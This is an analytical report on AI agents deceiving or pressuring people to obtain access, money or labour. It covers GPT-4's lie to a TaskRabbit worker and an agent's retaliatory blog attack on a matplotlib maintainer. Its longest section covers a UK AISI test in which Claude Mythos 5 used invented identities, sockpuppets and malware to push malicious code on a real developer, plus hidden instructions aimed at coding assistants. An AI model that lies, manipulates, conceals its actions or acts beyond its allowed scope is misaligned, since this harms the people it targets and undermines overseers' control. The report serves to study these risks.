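# AI systems that manipulate people into giving them access, money or labor

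## What it means for an AI system to trick people into helping it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a command line. An agent asked to book a flight, for example, might search the airlines' sites, compare fares, fill in the forms and save the confirmation. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes early agents built at METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. These agents have a simple design in which a program sends the model a goal and a list of actions it can take. The model writes its next action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads at the next step. This repeats until the agent gets stuck or reports that it has finished.

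An AI agent with an email account can write to anyone, and its messages can be false. Social engineering means getting a person to grant something by deceiving or pressuring them, without breaking any technical barrier. For example, a thief might stand at an office door with a heavy parcel until a polite employee holds it open. A pretext is the false identity or story that makes such a request look legitimate, such as a caller's claim to be from your bank's fraud department. A gatekeeper is a person whose approval releases access, money, code or labor, such as a help-desk worker who resets forgotten passwords, a payments clerk, or the maintainer of a software project, who decides which changes go into the shared code.

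An agent deceives when it makes a false statement or presents a false identity, and the falsehood helps it carry out its task. The word describes the agent's output, and whether anything like a human intention lies behind that output is a separate question. A help-desk worker who is tricked into handing over a password suffers the same harm with or without such an intention.

### Why an agent would need a person

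An agent may lack access (a password, an account, permission to change code), money, or labor that software cannot do. It can often get these without anyone's help, but four kinds of obstacle require a person. First, banks and phone companies check identity, and an agent has no identity documents. Second, software is not a legal person, so a contract or bank account has to be in the name of a human or a company. Third, someone has to do physical work, such as plugging in a server or signing for a delivery. Fourth, organizations reserve certain decisions for certain people, so an agent that does not bypass technical barriers still needs, for example, a maintainer to approve its code change.

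Getting past one of these obstacles tends to require getting past another. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), retells an incident that Anthropic had disclosed, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a security exercise. To publish a software package, it needed an account on a public package index, the account required an email address, and the email address required a phone number. The agent tried to get money for a number and failed. It then found a free email provider and completed the registration by other means. IST mentions no attempt to persuade anybody. Persuading a person is one way past an obstacle, and often not the easiest. Registering for accounts was harder for agents in 2023, when those that Kinniment and colleagues tested often failed to open an account with an email provider.

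An AI system that gets help from a person manipulates them only if it uses deception or pressure. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a forum post, says that an AI confined to a computer needs some way to command physical resources. It repeats a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which the AI does this through a human who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled". Blackmail is pressure, as are threats to someone's reputation and demands that continue until the person gives in. Fooling someone is deception, because the person acts on a false belief that the AI has planted. Payment is not manipulation when the worker knows what the job is and receives the money. Neither is honest persuasion, where the AI gives true reasons and the person is free to check and reject them.

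An AI agent can pay a worker in full and still lie about the job. In a 2023 test, a model gave a hired worker a false reason for needing help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. A workable way to judge whether someone was tricked is to ask whether they would have agreed if they had known who was asking and what for. By that standard, an agent's silence about being an AI matters only in some cases. A courier probably doesn't care who ordered the delivery, but a volunteer who gives up an evening to help what looks like a struggling student probably does care whether the student is real.

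### Two threats that share a mechanism

An AI system may deceive people because a criminal directed it to, or it may use deception to complete an innocent task without being instructed to, which is called unprompted deception. A payments clerk who opens a fraudulent request cannot tell which has happened and, for the moment, does not need to care. Kinniment and colleagues make the same distinction, between AI systems that people deploy to cause harm and systems that cause harm autonomously after a severe failure of alignment, the effort to make a model's goals match what its developers want.

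The two threats call for different evidence, as one of Kinniment and colleagues' tests shows. They gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 the task of obtaining a particular student's Harvard login by spear phishing, a deceptive message tailored to one recipient. The student had consented, and the researchers' procedure was to intercept the email and play the student's part themselves. The model refused ten times, in about 6% of the agent's actions, and each time a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence in which the model agreed to carry on. The researchers said they wanted to measure the agents' ability, "rather than their inclination". The method is sound for that purpose, but it removed the only information in the run about what the model would do without intervention.

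In much of the evidence on AI-written deception, a researcher or a criminal makes the decision to deceive, even where nobody edits a model's refusal, and measurement starts only afterwards. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent turns to deception in one task in a thousand and that one attempt in five succeeds. It then deceives someone in one task in five thousand. A criminal has already chosen deception, so the criminal's agent attempts it in nearly every task and deceives someone in about one in five. Phishing experiments help estimate how often attempts succeed, but not how often an agent turns to deception on its own. They may also overestimate the success rate if a human picked the target and polished the story.

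Capability still matters, because an agent that could not fool anyone would be harmless even if it were inclined to try. This was somewhat reassuring in 2023, when the METR agents completed only the easiest of twelve test tasks. It is much less reassuring now because, according to IST's analysis, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

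Evidence on whether agents are inclined to deceive people has to come from cases where an agent met an obstacle during an ordinary task and nobody told it to lie. Such evidence is scarcer and more recent. According to IST, the UK AI Security Institute described its July 2026 incident, in which an agent used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, as the first clear real-world case of such behavior without specific prompting.

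Who can prevent the deception also depends on whether an AI system is acting on its own initiative or a criminal is using it. Developers can address the first case directly by training models not to deceive, but a criminal can find a model without that training or retrain one. A check at the help desk works in both cases.

### Where the idea came from

Writers on AI risk described this behavior long before any model was capable of it. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One was a drive to acquire resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrated this with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it win,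 as would money for chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to get both. Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to take resources that others already hold.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same things, because those things raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists "social manipulation" among six "superpowers", next to hacking and economic productivity, and gives its uses as escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do. Bostrom reserves the word "superpower" for an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. Getting a password out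 of a tired help-desk worker doesn't require that level of ability, so the practical problem differs from the one in the book.

Philosophers have since questioned whether Bostrom's conclusion follows from his premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers what rationality alone would favor if an agent's desires were random. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires unchanged and having more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. An agent that wants only to bring you a quart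 of milk as fast as possible would lose time by hoarding anything. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in Bostrom's argument. But it may predict little, except perhaps about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because one often cannot tell which options give an agent more power without knowing its goals.

Much of this dispute does not apply to the simpler case of an agent and a help desk. The agent's goal is not random, since someone assigned it a task, and the useful resource depends on the obstacle it faces. For example, a password is obviously useful to an agent that cannot log in.

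Thorstad's gap remains, however, because it is still unclear whether the agent will lie to get the password. Gallow says that, in general, whether an agent tries depends on the downsides of trying, the chance of success and the consequences of failure. Sending a deceptive email takes almost no effort and a refusal leaves the agent roughly where it was, so both seem to favor trying. Training that makes a model averse to lying counts against sending the email, because a downside, as Gallow points out, is just something the agent does not want.

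How much harm an AI system would do to reach a goal has to be tested, and what models say about themselves is weak evidence. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, to cure cancer quickly, it would give every living human tumors for research. It said no and gave the right moral reasons, but this was a chat, with no half-finished task and nothing to gain. A model can also state a rule correctly and then reason its way to breaking it. In the incident with the software package, Claude noted in its reasoning that its next action would be a real attack on the real internet and was "not okay". It then concluded that its surroundings were staged, as its instructions had said, and went ahead.

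The subject also grew out of a common proposal to keep a dangerous AI on an isolated computer that could only exchange text with its operators. Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable AI would talk an operator into releasing it, and in 2002 he began testing this by playing the AI himself, with a volunteer as the gatekeeper. The two typed to each other for at least two hours, and a gatekeeper who still refused at the end received $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The release had to be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase did not count. Both players kept the conversation secret. Yudkowsky writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first three games, lost the next two and stopped. Tuxedage reports in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that a later player beat one opponent and then lost to two new ones, chosen because they had offered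 the most money to play.

The wins are evidence against the claim that typed words could never move a person who had firmly resolved to refuse. They support little else, because a handful of games among volunteers can't establish a success rate, a human played the AI every time, and what worked was kept secret. The volunteer also knew that the other side was trying to get out, which a real payments clerk does not know. On the other hand, the volunteer had to stay in the conversation for two hours and could not ask a colleague, while the clerk can hang up and ask one.

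### From obstacle to release

The box games isolated the moment at which a person decides. In an organization that moment sits inside a longer chain of steps:

1. The agent meets an obstacle. Say it has to finish a report, and the figures are in a system that it cannot log in to.
2. It picks a person who can remove the obstacle, here someone at the company's help desk.
3. It adopts an identity, for instance that of an employee who has access.
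4. It asks for what it needs.
5. The person decides whether to agree.
6. A check does or does not intervene. The help desk may have a rule that it calls the employee back on the number in the staff directory before it changes anything.
7. The help desk releases the resource, in this case a new password.

At the third step, an honest agent instead tells the help desk that it is an AI and what it is working on, and it may well get the figures that way.

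When a criminal directs the deception, a human can do the first three steps and leave the writing to the model. An agent on its own has to complete every step itself, and an early mistake spoils the later steps. The GPT-4 agent in the METR phishing test went wrong at the second step when it researched a different person with the same name as the student and personalized its email with what it had found. After a refusal at the fifth step, the agent can return to the second and write to somebody else. The new gatekeeper will not know about the first attempt unless the person who refused has reported it.

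## The CAPTCHA test of 2023 and the matplotlib case of 2026

The best-known example of an AI system deceiving someone to get help comes from a test of GPT-4. ARC Evals, the group now called METR, ran the test before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. OpenAI described it in a few lines of its system card, the report a developer publishes on how it tested a new model. Those lines drew more attention than ARC Evals had expected, so it published a much fuller transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, which uses colors to distinguish the model's words from those of the program that ran it and those of a researcher.

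### What GPT-4 did, and what people did for it

The researchers gave the agent a broad goal of copying itself and gathering resources, and the specific task of "hir[ing] a human" to open an account at 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, and to get the login details. The idea of using a person therefore came from the researchers, who also supplied an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, along with an email address, a phone number, a debit card with $250 on it and a name, Mary Brown, which the prompt labeled as fake. The agent had no browser, so it wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out, typed back what the page showed and was lenient when a command was unclear.

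The agent posted an accurate description of the job, offered $20 and picked a worker from the list. The worker asked whose email address to use, had the account ready about 15 minutes later and never asked who Mary was. That completed the task. Apart from the name, the agent had told the worker nothing false.

The agent then tried to log in to check the account and encountered another CAPTCHA. It wrote that it could delegate the puzzle to another instance of itself. A researcher replaced this with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The agent then asked the worker for help and sent a screenshot, and the worker solved the puzzle. The site presented a second one. Almost an hour into the conversation, the worker asked for the first time, with a laughing emoji, whether "Mary" was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should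 make up an excuse. It replied, "No, I'm not a robot. I have a vision impairment". The worker sent the second solution five minutes later.

The agent gave the worker five stars, a friendly review and a 10% tip before returning to the login page. By then the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher did not want to press the worker any further and ended the test, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

The lie gained the agent at most one solved puzzle. The worker had already solved the first CAPTCHA without any explanation, and had billed for the job and asked for a review before the agent requested this extra help, so the worker had other reasons to help. A truthful answer might have ended the conversation or made no difference.

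### The popular version and its critics

OpenAI's summary correctly said that the worker provided the results, but it left out the hint and the expired puzzle, and others embellished the story. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* reported that the model hired the worker by claiming a vision impairment, which puts the lie about an hour too early. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* had GPT-4 posing as a blind worker on the site. Boing Boing's *GPT 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) remarked that with cash for TaskRabbit "apparently anything is possible". The system card had concluded nearly the opposite, and Vice also reported that it called GPT-4 "ineffective" at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown in the wild.

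The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that GPT-4 had received massive human support, according to *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a blog post that builds on her analysis. The post adds that the main text of ARC's first write-up described the model navigating to the TaskRabbit site. A note visible only when a reader hovered over the text explained that a researcher was simulating the browser. The post overstates ARC's role when it claims that staff directed the model to log in, because in the transcript the agent decides by itself to check the account and the hint comes afterwards.

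Mitchell is right about the plan, the money and the browsing. Her objection applies less to the lie, because the researcher's hint sent the model back to the worker without suggesting what to say if challenged. But the prompt gave the agent a fake name, which suggests that it should pass for a person, so the deception was only partly unprompted. ARC Evals helped the model on purpose, to explore abilities "just beyond the reach of current models". The group no longer helped stuck agents in the tests that Kinniment and colleagues reported later that year.

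The 2023 test showed that a model could invent an excuse to suit the situation when it needed one, and that one stranger went on helping. A single conversation is not enough to estimate how often either would happen again.

Agents now need much less help than the researchers gave GPT-4. The newsletter Understanding AI reports METR's estimates that GPT-4 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take 12 hours. These estimates cover programming rather than conversation, but GPT-4's weakness in the TaskRabbit test was that it had trouble continuing a plan after meeting an obstacle, and the package-index agent in IST's account no longer had that weakness. Later tests directly measure whether agents can obtain money and labor. Deception of outsiders is also no longer limited to staged tasks,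 since Claude Mythos 5 reportedly tried to trick real developers into accepting malicious code in July 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Open source maintainers*.

### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent tried to influence Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, without hiding that it was an AI. The agent, using an account named MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small change that, by its own measurements, cut the running time of one operation by 36%. Shambaugh closed the submission because the work was meant for human contributors.

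Shambaugh explains his two reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to spare its volunteers extra reviewing. Shambaugh had also found this improvement himself and written it up as an exercise for beginners, which took longer than making the change would have.

The agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that he had made similar speed improvements. It then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and linked to it under the closed submission. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a second post from the same account, lists these steps under the heading "Counterattack". One of its lessons is "Research is weaponizable", and its plans include watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers.

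Matplotlib did not accept the code. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worthwhile. The attack had more effect on bystanders. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. This is only his impression, but it suggests how such pressure could work on a maintainer who cares what strangers think.

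This was social engineering by pressure, without a pretext. The agent identified itself as running on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run AI agents on their own machines, and complained that Shambaugh had refused it for being an AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) also noticed the account's string of crab and lobster emoji, a common sign of OpenClaw agents. The attack contained false statements, which Shambaugh calls obvious hallucinations. Because they were about Shambaugh himself, he knew they were false. They could not have tricked him into accepting the code, but they could make refusing it worse for him.

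Verifying the requester's identity is therefore no defense here, because Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI agent and it pressured him anyway. It helped that he was applying a project rule rather than a personal preference. He was also unusually well prepared. He writes that he had experimented with AI agents, had removed his personal details from data brokers and had time to publish a reply the same day. He doubts that the next thousand targets will be ready.

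### Whose idea was it?

A person may have told the agent to attack. When the security writer Bruce Schneier linked to the story in *Malicious AI* (2026), a reader replied that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

About a week after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh published the statement. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to comments and keep a blog, and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent then ran for six more days, and the operator did not explain why.

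The operator also shared the agent's "soul" document, a plain-text file that describes its personality and can be edited by the agent. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it not to stand down when it is right and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. It also tells the agent not to be an asshole. Nothing in it mentions retaliation, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator could not say when the line about not standing down was added, so the agent may have written it.

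Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Part of his evidence for the first possibility is that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. The agent also researched and wrote two posts of around a thousand words faster than a person could have. It later apologized and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling.

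Most of this is good evidence that software did the work, and makes the 5% scenario unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, because an operator could have typed one angry sentence in the seventh hour and left the same 59-hour record, with the same machine-written prose and the same speed. The main evidence that the idea wasn't the operator's is the operator's own denial, which comes from an anonymous person with a strong motive to make it. Shambaugh concedes that the operator's statement and the soul document could both be made up. A record of the operator's messages would settle the question, and the soul document's edit history would show who made the agent so combative, but neither is public. The model's developer may not be able to help either, because AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the model as unknown, and the operator claimed to have switched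 between several companies' models so that no company could see everything the agent did.

The attack also can't be attributed simply to either the agent or the operator. Even if the statement is entirely true and nobody ordered the attack, the operator ran an agent with a combative personality, told it to answer critics as it liked and didn't check what it published. Those choices removed most of what might have prevented the attack.

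Shambaugh argues that the answer matters less than people think, because easy, untraceable harassment is bad either way. He is right as far as the target is concerned. But the answer matters a great deal for estimating how often agents turn to such tactics unprompted, and for that purpose the matplotlib case is a probable but not established example. The TaskRabbit test was more artificial but is better documented, because ARC Evals published a transcript that identifies the source of each line.

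### What a catalogue of incidents can and cannot count

METR has since collected 44 such cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, where an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. The list began as material for a report on risks in February and March 2026, and METR adds new cases as it finds them. METR rates each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Each scale has four levels, and a Claude model does the finer scoring within a level.

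Twenty-five of the incidents involve both overreach and deception, and in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. The deception scale measures concealment from the people who oversee the agent, so the 25 are not necessarily cases of social engineering. Such concealment is like hiding a botched job from a boss, whereas social engineering means getting something from an outsider, such as a password from a help desk. METR gives no total for incidents in which an agent deceived an outsider. Another 18 of the 44 incidents come from METR's own tests of what models can do, where it was looking at cheating.

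The catalogue's definition probably also excludes some relevant cases. An agent that lies to a help desk to finish its user's report may be doing what the user wants, or at least nothing the user clearly ruled out. The same problem arises with MJ Rathbun, whose operator had told it to respond however it wanted.

The catalogue also cannot provide a rate, even for the behavior it covers. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and kept the 18 incidents that looked most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents that METR searched with an AI agent, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards and three are from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share may only mean that it publishes more detail than its competitors. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, which keeps the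 list closer to ordinary use. It warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

Calculating a rate of social engineering also requires the total number of tasks in which an agent got stuck and an outside person could have helped, including those in which it gave up, asked honestly or found another way. Neither METR's list nor the maintainer's blog includes that number. Developers are in the best position to count it because they have logs of what their agents do.

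## The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In the worst run of a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, an agent invented several people and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI has a complete log of what its agents did in the test and counted every run, including those in which nothing went wrong, whereas the matplotlib case has no such log or count.

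### The test

The agents were attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. Each agent worked without human help on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with standard hacking tools.

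AISI gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking when the public uses these models, to measure the most the models could do. The agents had no instructions about what not to do online, and AISI had no monitoring that could block an action as it happened. Open access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

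On July 28 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from one of the testing systems. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real public project, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs for unsanctioned actions, meaning actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
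|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

### The run that targeted a maintainer

Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, draws on AISI's technical report to describe the most serious run, which was by Mythos 5 and lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the public internet for terms connected with the fictional network and got some coincidental matches. These led it to two developers and a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, none of which had any connection to AISI. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that a developer's email address also happened to use a domain the agent had already seen in network records inside the test.

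The agent wrongly concluded that a machine inside the simulated network would automatically download the project's next release. It expected that if the maintainer accepted its code, the code would reach that machine and let the agent in. In fact, deceiving the maintainer would have brought the agent no closer to the flag, but could have sent malware to the project's real users. Unlike the GPT-4 agent's mix-up in METR's phishing test, this mistake did not make the agent's messages less convincing, because they were about the maintainer's own project.

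Mythos 5 looked up the developers' email addresses and past activity and created accounts under false identities. It used one account to submit what looked like an ordinary bug fix, with malware hidden in it. The agent also wrote to the developers under invented names and sent five file transfers. Two contained malware, and the agent used the other three to try to persuade the maintainer to accept and release the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the transfers. The agent also left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants, to get the developer's own assistant to run the code if the developer would not.

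Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, examined the submission and publicly warned the maintainer that it contained malware. The agent denied this. It then replaced the malicious part with a new variant and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

A second account then joined the discussion, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. This was a sockpuppet, a false account that makes one actor look like several independent people. Human attackers had earlier used the same tactic on the maintainer of xz Utils, a widely used compression tool. Willison (2026), the programmer who also commented on the matplotlib case, describes a diagram from AISI's report that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning at this point. The agent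 planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own rebuttal "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

Mythos 5's deception was much more calculated than GPT-4's improvised excuse in the TaskRabbit test. The model predicted how a reader would interpret the gap between two messages and arranged the gap to create a false impression.

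Demir told Reuters, according to SC Media, that he did not realize he was arguing with AI agents and that he began to doubt his own conclusions when both accounts contradicted him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The agent briefly gained control inside that environment but did not escape it or obtain any passwords. The maintainer then also concluded that the submission contained malware and closed it. By then the agent had considered continuing under a new identity.

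Demir had already found the malware, but comments from two unfamiliar accounts still made him hesitate. He resolved his doubts by running the code. A maintainer who relied only on the discussion would have seen one user objecting and two apparently separate users replying.

We don't know what this maintainer would have decided without the warning, so the refusal is weak evidence that maintainers in general would resist. The refusal depended partly on a stranger with the right skills choosing to spend time on someone else's project. UK AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

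### What nine runs in 43 measures

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, contained at least one unsanctioned action. If the runs were independent, this result would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35%.

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. Gooding also describes agents in separate runs finding a login credential that one run had exposed and taking over the account. An agent that finds a working false account has less to do, and perhaps less to decide, than one that has to create it, so its run is poor evidence of how often an agent would start such a scheme by itself.

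Many of the 19 actions involved only software, such as setting up malicious code repositories, sharing accounts between agents, or making tools on the test machine reachable from outside, so the 21% also doesn't measure how often agents deceived people. AISI says the cases came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

Published accounts describe one run in which Mythos 5 lied to developers. They also say that, apparently in a different run, it posed as a human when appealing GitHub's suspension of its account. That makes one or two runs out of 43, or roughly 2% to 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be several times lower or higher. These figures count attempts, and the available evidence suggests that the attempt to manipulate the maintainer failed.

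Neither percentage applies to ordinary office work, because the agents were assigned to attack a network, with hacking tools and without the usual filters. An agent preparing a sales report has a different task and will usually run with those filters on. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behavior is in other contexts, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

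### How much the setup explains

AISI names several causes. The agent pursued its goal persistently, the task was hard, and a faulty prompt sometimes made it harder. The agent also had open internet access, and nobody had told it not to use that access against people or to avoid social engineering. Willison thinks the open access and the missing instructions matter most. He was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and he found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet and no cyber filters attacked real targets.

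Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators asked whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new models. In this case, at least, some of the evidence comes from outside the organizations that might benefit. Demir gave his own account to Reuters, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

The faulty prompt is a more specific cause of the behavior than persistence. AISI had given agents on the newer, harder network the prompt for the older one. That prompt listed the intended entry point as out of bounds, so an agent that took it at face value would conclude that no permitted solution existed. Persistence describes the behavior more than it explains it, since a persistent agent could have kept looking for a way through the simulated network or reported that it was stuck.

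AISI replies that the prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. This is good evidence against the claim that only an impossible task produces such actions, but it is less conclusive about deception. According to Gooding, the two most serious Mythos 5 runs both had the faulty prompt, and these presumably include the one that targeted the maintainer. The published accounts don't show that an agent with a correct prompt lied to a person.

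The agent could reach the maintainer because it had open internet access. Other models had the same access, so it does not explain why the agent chose to lie. The five models in the last row of AISI's count took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took such action in one run of 35. It is not clear whether AISI gave the faulty prompt to every model equally often, which weakens this comparison.

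AISI later ran a more controlled comparison, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 different hacking challenges and ran each of eight models on them 200 to 500 times. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the agent was already stuck, and an AI system simulated everything the agent encountered, including the maintainers. The researchers recorded how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model did not go through with an attack, they classified the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

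| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
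| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

All eight models faced the same kind of situation, and their rates ranged from 0% to 60%. Willison's point therefore applies to the opportunity, but what happens next depends heavily on the model.

The right-hand column affects how to read the low scores. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Its rate might rise if those obstacles became easier to overcome. Claude Opus 5 usually stopped because it judged the attack out of scope, which is a better reason to expect restraint from a more capable successor.

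These figures are closer than METR's catalogue to the rate called for in the previous section, because in every run a stuck agent could have turned to an outsider. They still don't measure deception directly. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but tried to influence a human reviewer in only 6%. Both figures could be too low, because many of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The two rates were closer together in the other models.

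Newer Anthropic models may have behaved better because they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the newer models' behavior, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

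GPT-6 Astra's 32% has the opposite problem. In 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might be more careful with real people. But *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier AISI test, the model often considered what its instructions allowed and attacked anyway. In some of its reasoning it classified the attack on an outsider as permitted.

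### Whether the agent thought the people were real

During the July run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if AISI had created them for the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the incident was closer to continuing a role-play outside the test without realizing it, and clearer labeling of tests might prevent a repeat. But if it would also have lied to people it believed were real, the concern extends to ordinary work, where nothing would suggest that help desk staff are part of a test.

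AISI's August report did not settle whether the agent knew it was acting in the real world. According to SC Media, the agent's reasoning sometimes suggested that it did, and at other times that it mistook its surroundings for the test environment.

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated by changing the information available to the agent. On a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the account was older than the exercise, that the attack would have consequences for real people, and that the developers were outside the authorized targets. The model then continued the task for up to 50 turns with simulated replies, so nothing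 reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

With about four of the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Preparing an attack counted as continuing it. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When they were simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

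A mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the result doesn't show that Mythos 5 attacked in full awareness that the person was real, because answering a question about harm is different from raising it unprompted. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the other runs, the agent may never have considered whether the maintainer was real. Such an agent is dangerous for a different reason from one that mistakes a real person for a simulated one, and clearer evidence that the person is real might not change its behavior.

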